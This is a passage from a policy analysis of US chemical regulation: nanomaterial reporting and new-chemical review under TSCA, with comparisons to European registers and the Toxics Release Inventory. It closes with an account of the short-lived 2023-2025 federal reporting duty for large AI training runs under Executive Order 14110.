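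EPA's estimate of staff time also suggests that scientists may not read the reports. It allows 6.4 hours for each report, with about 1.3 for helping companies, 3.1 for processing data, two for reviewing claims that information is confidential, and none for a toxicologist to read the report. EPA may, however, pay for scientific assessment from another budget. Under the voluntary programme, by contrast, EPA put each submission through a process like its review of a new chemical. By January 2009 that process had not identified any material that called for action to prevent an unreasonable risk.

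A restriction that began with a section 8(a) report would be good evidence that the rule works as EPA intended. In its updates to the OECD, EPA describes many limits on nanomaterials, such as requirements for protective equipment and bans on releases to water, but all of them apply to materials that came through new-chemical review. For section 8(a), the OECD gives only the number of notifications and the types of material. These summaries are short and might leave out an isolated case. They also don't cover whether EPA has penalised a company for failing to report.

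Reports can be useful without leading to a restriction. EPA might conclude from a report that a material is safe enough to ignore, or use several reports to decide which tests to order. It would have to publish its conclusions to show that it had used the reports in these ways. Both renewal requests list "an aggregated report of the information submitted" among EPA's tasks. But on the 2024 form, EPA answered that the question about plans to publish results did not apply.

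### Reporting in Europe

France requires much more reporting than the United States. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year have had to declare it annually to a national register, R-Nano. In the first year they filed more than 3,000 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes, which shows that a government can obtain thousands of filings on nanomaterials if it defines the duty broadly. The low threshold, the inclusion of distributors and the absence of a test for novel properties all raise the number, so it does not show that American companies were breaking the law.

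The French register has collected many declarations, but ANSES, the agency that manages it, has criticised much of the information as incomplete or unreliable. A toxicologist may learn little from a declaration that names a material but does not describe its particles properly.

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, has a similar problem. Companies must register chemicals to sell them in significant quantities, and for several years they have had to include specific information on nanoscale forms. German authorities reviewed these requirements after five years and concluded that they had not produced enough data on the forms and uses of nanomaterials on the European market. Their reasons, which OECD summarises, resemble problems EPA has had. Some test methods did not exist or did not suit nanomaterials, companies had no duty to update their registrations, and the rules for grouping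 similar forms were too complex to apply with confidence. A company that bought a coarse material and made it nanoscale did not have to register the result.

European governments have tried harder to find out why filings are low than EPA's published figures suggest EPA has. The Netherlands volunteered to run pilot inspections to learn how companies decided whether to register a nanoscale form, choosing the companies from a list supplied by the European Chemicals Agency. France began its own enforcement action to make companies update their files, according to OECD. Similar checks in the United States could show whether companies that have not filed are exempt, confused or evading the rule.

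### Telling the public

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a more hopeful example of requiring reports without setting limits. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Industrial sites above certain size and quantity thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release to air, water and land. The TRI law does not cap these releases, though other laws may. EPA publishes the figures for every site, so anyone can compare a local factory with others.

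Reported releases then fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, counting only the industries and chemicals that the TRI covered throughout. Publicity is a plausible cause. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in 1989 when EPA first released the data. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the news later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

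This evidence links publicity to behaviour, but it does not show that publicity caused the whole decline. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and EPA ran a voluntary programme to reduce some of the same chemicals. A company could also lower its reported total by switching to an unlisted chemical or by dropping below the reporting threshold.

The figures may be inaccurate, because companies report their own releases and may estimate rather than measure them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the changes in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that some companies had not estimated their releases accurately. Some of the fall in releases reported to the TRI may therefore not have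 happened.

Even with these doubts, the TRI has two advantages over the nanomaterial rule. Its reports are annual and public, so anyone can see whether a site's releases are rising or falling. The nanomaterial rule requires only one report on each nanoscale form, so EPA has no later figure to compare it with. If the rule led a manufacturer to improve its ventilation or choose a less hazardous coating, the reports would not show it.

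The TRI's other advantage is that investors, journalists, neighbours and competitors can act on the published figures, as well as EPA, and managers know this when they compile them. A confidential report puts pressure on a company only if officials read it and have the time and legal power to act on it. The nanomaterial reports are only partly public, and in its 2020 forecast EPA allowed time for a confidentiality claim with each of the 285 reports it expected per year.

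Confidentiality protects manufacturing details that can be worth money to a competitor, and companies might tell EPA less if everything became public. But the TRI publishes the quantities companies release, not their manufacturing methods. EPA could publish similar facts about nanomaterials, such as the number of workers exposed or the amount released, and keep the manufacturing methods confidential. This would give people outside the agency some information to respond to, though in a small industry even these facts might identify a product, and the effect on companies' behaviour would remain uncertain.

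## New-chemical review and the limits it sets

The nanomaterial reporting rule sets no limits on nanomaterials, but new-chemical review under section 5 of TSCA does, for materials that are not on the TSCA Inventory. EPA has reviewed almost 300 premanufacture notices (PMNs) for nanoscale materials since 2005, according to *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The materials include carbon nanotubes, fullerenes and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. EPA has let companies make such materials under binding conditions.

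### From notice to Inventory

A company that plans to make or import a new chemical can ask EPA for a meeting before it files. Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 14 had not asked for one, mostly because they or their consultants already knew the process. The company then files its premanufacture notice (PMN) online, and EPA checks that it is complete. The 90-day review period starts only when the notice passes this check.

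The notice describes the chemical's expected uses, production volume, releases and exposures, as far as the company knows them or can reasonably find out. The company must submit test data it already has, but it doesn't have to run any tests before filing. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, pointed out in a critique of the programme before the 2016 reform that almost every other developed country required a minimum set of data.

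EPA's reviewers then estimate where the chemical will go if it escapes, how much of it workers will encounter and how toxic it may be. If nobody has measured these things, the reviewers predict them from similar chemicals or use computer models. Denison cited one chemical whose toxicity to aquatic life EPA's method had underestimated by a factor of about a thousand. He added that such methods did not work, or did not exist, for several large classes of chemicals, including inorganic ones. Many nanomaterials are inorganic, and for any nanomaterial, a prediction from molecular structure alone would miss effects that come from particle size.

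EPA can extend the review for good cause by up to 90 days, for a total of 180. It must publish its reasons, and the extension can be challenged in court. GAO reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA had used this power only once since 2016, after a government shutdown. Instead, EPA asks the company to suspend the 90-day period voluntarily. Companies nearly always agree, and they have little reason to refuse, since they cannot start without a decision. EPA therefore does not consider the deadline missed, even when a review has taken years. EPA searched six years of records for reviews that had overrun without a suspension and found 22, of which 20 were late by a week or less.

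If EPA misses the deadline, it may have to refund the company's fee, but the company must still wait for a decision. EPA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) that it is still required to make one. After EPA decides and the company begins production, the company files a notice of commencement and EPA adds the chemical to the Inventory.

Companies that plan to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption instead. EPA has 30 days to decide, and grants the exemption only if it determines that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. The exemption covers only the applicant. EPA has allowed some new nanomaterials under exemptions, but only where companies tightly controlled exposure.

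### What EPA can decide

EPA must end its review of a PMN with one of five findings, unless the company withdraws.

| EPA's finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company can start without restrictions |
| EPA has too little information to judge | An order restricts the chemical, or bars it until the company has done tests |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk | The same kind of order |
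| The company will make large amounts, with substantial release or exposure | An order with restrictions |
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | An order or a rule restricts or bans it |

EPA rarely refuses a notice outright. Its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* cover 2,357 notices that the agency completed between June 2016 and 1 November 2025, including some for engineered microorganisms and new uses of existing chemicals. Companies could go ahead without restrictions in 790 cases (34%) and with restrictions in 1,055 (45%). They withdrew 489 notices (21%). EPA issued orders barring companies from going ahead in only 23 cases (1%), sometimes just until the company had done more tests, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of those orders.

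The 1% may understate how often review stops a chemical. EPA's figures do not include the reasons for withdrawals, and some companies may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal or costly conditions. The agency also denied a larger share of exemption requests, 370 of the 2,661 it completed in the same period, or 14%.

### Consent orders and significant new use rules

When a finding calls for restrictions, EPA usually negotiates a consent order with the company. Denison counted well over 1,000 consent orders in TSCA's history, but only four restrictions based on a finding that a new chemical presented an unreasonable risk. An order can cap production, limit the chemical to certain uses, require protective equipment, restrict releases or demand new tests. The company has to sign the order, which can take time. In November 2025, 58 notices were waiting for a signature.

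A consent order binds only the company that signed it. Once the chemical is on the Inventory, a competitor could otherwise make it without the same precautions. EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule (SNUR), which usually defines any departure from the order's conditions as a significant new use. Suppose an order bars a manufacturer from releasing a material to rivers. Under the matching SNUR, a competitor can make the material without notifying EPA as long as it also keeps the material out of rivers. A competitor that wants to release the material to rivers must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand and wait for a finding.

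A SNUR requires notice and review but doesn't itself set a limit. Denison considered this a weakness, because EPA had to take a further step to restrict the competitor. That objection has been weaker since 2016, because a company that files a notice can no longer go ahead if EPA does nothing. The SNUR also works much like a limit for a competitor that doesn't want to spend months in review.

TSCA now gives EPA 90 days after an order to start work on a matching SNUR or decide against one. In the first half of 2026, the agency published 64 final and 56 proposed SNURs, all for chemicals that had come through PMNs, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). EPA can also issue a SNUR for a chemical it has cleared without restrictions if it thinks other uses could be dangerous.

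Ignoring these duties can be expensive. In June 2026 EPA announced a $450 million settlement with the chemical maker Chemours, subject to court approval. The case mainly concerned pollution covered by other laws, but the complaint also alleged missing or inadequate section 5 notices.

### The 2016 change of default

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after filing notice with EPA, unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since then, the company has had to wait for EPA to make a formal finding, even if that takes longer than 90 days.

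The old default kept the workload manageable. EPA made formal findings on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from review. Lynn Bergeson and Richard Engler, whose firm advises chemical companies, write in *TSCA Chemical Safety* (2026) that before 2016 EPA reviewed every new chemical, including those it dropped, but did not have to publish its reasoning. The 2016 reform required a formal decision on every notice, which EPA describes as a roughly fivefold increase in work.

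The two defaults differ in who bears the consequences when EPA is slow. Under the old one, workers and the public bore the risk of a chemical that EPA had not finished assessing. Under the new one, the company loses sales while it waits, and its customers go without the product. The public can also be worse off if the new chemical would have replaced a more dangerous one. The new default weakens the deadline, too. EPA once had to act within 90 days or lose its chance to stop the chemical before production, but now a late decision costs it at most a refund of the company's fee.

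The current law also changes what happens when EPA lacks data on a new chemical. Under the old law, EPA had difficulty requiring tests without evidence of risk, a problem Denison called a Catch-22, and this applied to new chemicals too. The agency could also act if the company planned to make large quantities and exposure would be substantial, but if it could not make its case, the company could start making the chemical. Under the current law, EPA can issue an order because it has insufficient information, and it cannot let the chemical through merely because it knows too little to object.

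The default leaves open how strict EPA will be, because officials who must make a finding still have a great deal of room in deciding what to find. EPA's figures imply that, excluding withdrawn notices, the agency restricted or barred 78% of the submissions it decided in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, 31% from 2019 to 2021, and 77% from 2022 to 2025. (A federal fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.) The mix of chemicals may have varied, but the statute did not change, so much of the swing probably reflects the policies of different administrations.

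### Limits on nanomaterials

EPA has little data on new nanomaterials and cites this as the reason for the conditions it sets. Its orders and SNURs require protective equipment for workers and limit each material to the uses in the company's notice. They also bar releases to surface water or directly to the air. In some cases the agency has required tests of the material's health and environmental effects, or engineering controls such as equipment that keeps dust out of the workplace.

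Denison described one case from a redacted consent order that EPA had released. A manufacturer filed a PMN for a carbon nanotube without test data. EPA wrote that it was "unable to determine the potential for human health effects" and concluded that the nanotube might present an unreasonable risk. It let the company start manufacturing, but required one test and set what Denison called modest restrictions on use and workplace exposure.

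EPA had no test data on the nanotube's environmental effects either, but it expected no significant effects, required no environmental tests and set no controls on releases. Denison attributed the difference from its health finding to what EPA already knew about similar materials. Because there was evidence that certain carbon nanotubes behave like asbestos in the body, the agency saw grounds for concern about this one. It had no such evidence for the environment, so it treated a lack of data as a sign of safety. EPA's more recent account of its conditions includes bars on releases to water and air, which suggests that it has since become more cautious.

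The order in that case covered one company. EPA would have had to issue a SNUR to hold other manufacturers of the same nanotube to the order's terms, and those manufacturers would then have had to file a notice to ask to depart from them. EPA reported in its latest update to the OECD, which runs to May 2025, that it was reviewing one such notice for a single-walled carbon nanotube, along with six PMNs for multi-walled carbon nanotubes and graphene.

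These limits apply to one substance at a time, and they do not cover nanoscale forms of chemicals already on the Inventory. If a section 8(a) report on nanoscale titanium dioxide revealed a danger, EPA would have to use section 6, the part of TSCA for restricting existing chemicals, or write a SNUR for future uses. The section 6 process is slow. Bergeson and Engler report that in the decade after the 2016 reform, EPA completed risk evaluations for only 15 existing chemicals and issued final restrictions on five, and that companies or other groups were challenging all of those restrictions in court.

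The main pollution laws also set no general emission limit for nanomaterials. The Clean Air Act has standards for fine particles, but they are based on the total mass of all particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, to which nanoparticles add very little. A Clean Water Act permit may limit how much silver a factory discharges, for example, but the limit does not depend on whether the silver is nanoscale.

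Workplace limits designed for nanomaterials are mostly advisory. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, recommends no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day, but it cannot enforce that limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can enforce its own limits, but it has none specific to carbon nanotubes, and its general limit for dust fine enough to reach deep into the lungs is 5,000 micrograms per cubic metre. GAO notes that OSHA acknowledges many of its limits are out of date. Most date from the early 1970s. A worker who handles a new nanotube under a consent order may therefore have much stronger legal protection than one who handles a nanoscale form of a listed chemical.

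### Missing data and missed deadlines

Most companies have told EPA little about how toxic their new chemicals are. According to figures Denison cited, 67% of premanufacture notices contained no test data, 85% had none on health and more than 95% had none on toxicity to wildlife. Those figures predate the 2016 reform, which made it easier for EPA to act when a notice lacks data but did not require companies to run a standard set of tests before filing.

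EPA has also been slow. GAO found that in most years from 2017 to 2022, the agency completed fewer than 10% of its PMN reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days, the most the law allows even with an extension. One in ten of the notices EPA received in 2018 was still under review in May 2022.

EPA's main explanation is a lack of money and staff. The office that runs TSCA had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal year 2022, but had estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the new-chemicals division had two human health risk assessors, and EPA hoped to have about 11. An earlier reorganisation had moved about 15% of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to other work. New recruits needed long training, and the computer system was unreliable.

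GAO accepted that resources mattered but also blamed poor planning. EPA had no long-term strategy for recruiting and keeping the staff it needed. Two years later, GAO found that the division still did not follow most of the practices GAO recommends for managing a federal programme. The division had drafted a strategic plan without consulting outsiders or working out what each goal would cost.

Companies cause some of the delay. They often send missing information after the review has begun, and EPA then has to redo part of its assessment. The agency studied 94 such cases and found that this rework could happen several times in one review and add months to it.

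By 1 November 2025, 446 notices were pending, 144 of which were waiting for information or a signature from the company. EPA had received 175 notices in the previous fiscal year and completed 148. At that rate, it would need about three years to clear the pending notices even if no new ones arrived.

The backlog has barely changed since. In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, counted 453 cases pending on 28 May 2026. Of those, 416 were more than 90 days old and 307 more than a year old. Beveridge & Diamond's count, which appears to include requests for exemptions, was 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January. EPA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut its TSCA staff by the equivalent of about 61 full-time employees.

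### Industry's complaint

Chemical companies object first to the delay. Bergeson and Engler put the average review at more than 500 days and count about 185 PMN decisions a year from 2017 to 2024, compared with over 700 before the reform. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed in its later study had experienced delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, ten that it had cost them money, and six that it favoured existing chemicals, which competitors can sell without waiting. Industry groups also told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so slow reviews may prolong exposure to more harmful ones.

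That last argument has some force, but it assumes that the new chemical is safer, which the review is meant to find out. If most notices contain no health data, EPA often cannot confirm a company's belief that its chemical is safer. An environmental group told GAO that companies could shorten reviews by sending more complete information at the start. It also argued that speed is the wrong measure for a programme meant to assess risks thoroughly before a chemical reaches the market.

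The American Chemistry Council also blames the reform for companies submitting fewer new chemicals. PMNs did fall, from 416 in fiscal year 2017 to 152 in 2025. But most of the drop in EPA's figures came in one year, from 371 in 2018 to 178 in 2019. EPA finalised a new fee schedule in October 2018, the first month of fiscal year 2019, so higher fees may explain part of the fall.

Companies also object to how readily EPA imposes restrictions. Bergeson and Engler write that the agency now restricts every new chemical except those with low hazard, whatever data the company provides. By their account, 85% of new chemicals have faced some restriction since the reform, compared with about 24% before. They think EPA used to give more weight to whether anyone was likely to encounter a harmful dose. A toxic chemical can pose little risk if it never leaves a sealed reactor.

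The 85% figure is higher than EPA's own statistics suggest. The agency restricted or barred 58% of the notices on which it made a finding between 2016 and late 2025. Bergeson and Engler may be including chemicals that EPA cleared but also made subject to a SNUR, which the agency counts as unrestricted. Their complaint fits recent practice better. Beveridge & Diamond reports that in roughly the first half of 2026, EPA cleared only 13 submissions as "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. It found that every other submission it decided on might present one.

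EPA can reply that the law requires it to issue an order if it finds that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that it has too little information to judge. Such an order also usually lets the company sell its product. But this reply is weaker when the company has done extensive tests. Bergeson and Engler point out that EPA gives no credit for a registration under Europe's REACH law, which requires data from the start. If good data rarely lead to lighter conditions, companies have less reason to produce them.

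### Environmental groups' complaint

Environmental groups think EPA approves chemicals on too little evidence. Denison criticized the missing tests, but he also objected that EPA typically reviews a chemical only once, before production, when even the manufacturer is guessing how much it will sell and to whom. Canada and the European Union ask for more information as production grows, but under TSCA most companies did not have to tell EPA even if production or use changed greatly.

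Denison conceded that early review has advantages. EPA can raise a concern before the company has spent much money, while the chemical or its manufacturing process can still be redesigned. A full set of tests at that stage would also be expensive for products that may never sell; by his account, only about half of the chemicals EPA reviewed entered commerce. Consent orders and SNURs offer a partial solution, since EPA can allow a narrow set of uses and require a new notice before anyone goes beyond them. But companies can increase volume within the permitted uses without notifying EPA, unless the order or SNUR also limits volume.

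The other concern is that EPA is under pressure to approve new chemicals. It now considers whether a notice qualifies for priority under an executive order on speeding up permits for data centres. In August 2026 two advocacy groups sued over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Priority changes the order in which EPA reviews chemicals, not the legal test for approving them, and a lawsuit does not prove that an approval was wrong. But with a large backlog and a shrinking staff, officials can speed up most quickly by examining each chemical less closely.

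### Attempts at reform

Republicans in both chambers of Congress drafted changes to TSCA in early 2026. The House draft would speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns that EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). It would also give priority to chemicals that are safer than existing ones or that matter for national security and supply chains. The House draft would revise many parts of the statute, while the Senate draft concentrated on new-chemical review, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* by the law firm Wiley.

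Supporters of the Senate draft said the current process was uncertain and costly and discouraged innovation, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. Borst's *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill* (2026) quotes environmental groups calling the draft "worse than we could have imagined." Michal Freedhoff, who used to run EPA's chemicals office, told senators that some provisions would let chemicals reach the market without a formal EPA review, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026). For those chemicals, Congress would undo the main change it made in 2016.

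EPA has tried to speed up reviews without a new statute. In December 2024 it amended its regulations on premanufacture notices, significant new use rules and low-volume exemptions, and the changes may reduce delays. An environmental group, Alaska Community Action on Toxics, is the lead challenger to the amendments in a federal appeals court, which scheduled arguments for August 2026.

EPA's power to charge fees under TSCA was due to lapse at the end of September 2026, and the drafts would have tied its renewal to the other changes. With elections approaching, Congress extended the power only until 11 December and postponed the other changes, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought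 the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but was unlikely to change much else in the law.

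## The US reporting duty for AI training runs, 2023 to 2025

The closest American counterpart to the nanomaterial reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training or planning to train the largest AI models. The department surveyed some of these companies and proposed a permanent rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final.

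### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

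Until Commerce could set its own technical conditions, the order used training compute to decide which models counted. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster, meaning linked machines in one data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need

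10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days,

to complete a run at the main threshold. Real training uses only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At a third of it, the run would take about five weeks.

Developers had to tell the government about "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" these models, including how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who owned and held each model's weights (its parameters) and how they kept the weights secure. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what they had done to make the model safer. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

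Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report any tests they had conducted on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. This interim wording did not require new tests, and neither does Section 8(a) of TSCA.

The order gave Commerce no power to refuse, delay or change a training run. A developer could report a planned run one day and start it the next. If a report alarmed officials, they would have needed another law to act. EPA is in a similar position when it receives a nanomaterial report, but TSCA separately gives it powers to restrict a chemical. The order's reporting section cited no equivalent powers for AI models.

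The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers that used their machines to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. This requirement relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The rules would have given the government a source of information other than the developer.

### The survey of January 2024

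Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports and gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys industries that matter for defence. BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, according to its later Federal Register notice (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told an audience at Stanford that the survey would cover some of AI companies' most sensitive projects, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

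BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Under the nanomaterial rule, each company must work out for itself whether it has to report, and many may never do so. BIS could choose its respondents because a run of 10^26 operations needs so much hardware that few companies can attempt one. This method misses any company BIS has not heard of, while a general rule would at least put the duty on those companies too.

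### The proposed rule

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed such a rule. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a pilot for it. Companies would email BIS every quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July or October, if they had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months of the due date.

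BIS would reply with detailed questions on the topics in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fill gaps in an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that had filed once but had nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. EPA's rule has no such requirement.

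The amount of warning would depend on when a company planned and started a run relative to the reporting deadlines. If it planned the run at least six months ahead, its first notice would arrive between three and six months before the start. EPA's 135 days, about four and a half months, falls in the middle of that range. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 June would not have to tell BIS until 15 July, six weeks after training began. The proposal also did not define when a company counts as planning a run, whereas EPA's guidance ties a manufacturer's intent to concrete steps such as signing a supply contract.

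BIS kept the main threshold but specified how to count operations towards it. Training included both the initial stage and later ones, such as adjusting a model in response to human feedback. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counted as two operations, as in engineers' usual formula. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

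The rule would have applied to very few organisations. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. The main threshold was higher than the training compute of all or nearly all models then in use, according to BIS, so the rule was aimed mostly at the next generation of models.

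### Arguments over the proposal

Commerce Secretary Raimondo defended the rule as a way to help the government keep pace with AI, and Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said it would help officials understand how capable and secure the most advanced systems were. These are reasons to want information, but they do not explain what the government would do if a report revealed a serious danger.

In Omaar (2024), *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to using computing thresholds as the trigger for reporting. Compute is an imprecise guide to danger, since two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. But a rule based on measured abilities could not require notice before training, because there would be no model to test.

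Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for less regulation, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the reports would burden developers, might stifle innovation and would threaten proprietary information. The objection about burden is the weakest, at least on BIS's figures, because a few hundred hours of paperwork is little work for a company that can afford such a run.

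Secrecy is a more serious problem. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, warned that the government could end up creating a "target list" for foreign hackers. Nancy Mace, the Republican chairwoman, cited his warning at a congressional hearing in March 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The reports would have put the locations of large clusters and the defences around model weights in one agency's files. In its proposal, BIS called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, so it had not yet settled the matter.

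### Does the Defense Production Act cover routine reporting?

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) outlines the Act's three remaining parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government contracts, Title III provides loans and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains general provisions. One of these, section 705, lets the president require reports from any person for the Act's purposes, including "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base".

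In the proposed rule, BIS tried to connect each type of report to defence supply. It said officials needed to know who was developing large models so that they could judge whether the government should stimulate more development. They needed safety and security information because military equipment might use the models and would have to work reliably. They needed to know about dangerous abilities so that the defence industry could prepare for enemies who acquired them.

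The attorneys general of 20 states objected in a letter to Raimondo, which Mace summarized as saying that the Act allows the government to promote production, not to "gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies". Mace added that the country was not at war, and that any AI emergency would not be temporary, so the new powers had no natural end. At the same hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, praised the order's balance between innovation and equity, but did not address the Act in his opening statement.

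In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte asked Raimondo what AI developers had to do with military supply chains. She answered that defence technology now includes AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones as well as tanks and missiles. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) called her answer an evasion, arguing that there was no shortage of AI for the government to remedy.

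Some of these objections go too far. Mace said that companies would have to notify the government if they were "even considering" a new AI system, but the order's compute thresholds exempted almost every system. A reporting duty also does little to block development if it leaves developers free to proceed. The absence of a war does not settle whether the Act applies, because the Act covers peacetime preparation and defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

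Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made a more careful case against the order. Mehra traced the Act's use from Korean War materials to pandemic ventilators and argued that it had consistently been used to secure tangible goods in a crisis, and that a general duty to disclose information about AI had too little connection with that purpose. But Mehra conceded that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from section 705.

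That concession matters because section 705 lets the government ask questions even when there is no shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies in an earlier survey that it had completed more than 60 such studies since 1986, in fields from rocket propulsion to healthcare. A single survey of AI developers fits this practice well. Quarterly reports with no end date are harder to describe as a study, and questions about whether a model can copy itself seem closer to safety regulation than to supply planning. EPA's task in 2017 was simpler because Congress had written section 8(a) specifically to let it demand reports about chemicals.

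No court ruled on the dispute before Trump revoked the order, but the order may still have strengthened the government's legal position. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to allow the model's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the threat probably relied on Title I. That title is far more coercive than the power to collect information, and Republicans had called even the much milder reporting duty overreach. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all, though it did not make every demand lawful.

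### What is known about the reports

BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the survey. It did not name the companies, say how many answered or describe their answers. It gave its estimate of zero to 15 covered companies more than seven months after sending the survey. It cited a public tally by outside researchers to support the statement that the threshold exceeded nearly all existing models. BIS may have been avoiding any hint of what companies had told it, or the survey may not have given it a firmer number.

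The law partly required this secrecy. Section 705 bars officials from publishing confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. In its letter for the earlier survey, BIS promised to publish results only in aggregate and said that even the fact of a company's participation was exempt from freedom-of-information requests. *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), a lawsuit that Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed two weeks before the AI survey went out, sought Commerce's own records mentioning AI and the Act. Even if it had fully succeeded, the lawsuit would not have made later survey answers public.

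There is no public example of the government changing a policy, warning a developer or investing in a defence because of a report. BIS said that the proposed rule followed the pilot survey, but did not say what it had learned from the survey. Officials may have used the answers in secret, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that the reports were useless. However, outsiders cannot judge whether the duty worked. EPA has at least published how many nanomaterial reports it received.

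### Revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists the revoked order as item (ggg). BIS had not finalized its reporting rule by then, and the rule never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. An order Trump issued in 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

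The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to collect the reports, but did not remove the department's power to survey companies. Commerce could have sent AI developers another mandatory survey under section 705 whenever the Act was in force.

The nanomaterial rule has lasted much longer. EPA published it eight days before Trump's first inauguration, and it outlasted industry's request for repeal and remained in force under Biden and in Trump's second term. The main legal difference is that EPA had finished its rule and BIS had not. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but an agency normally has to issue a new rule to remove an old one. If BIS had completed its rule before Trump's second inauguration, revoking Biden's order would not have been enough to remove it.

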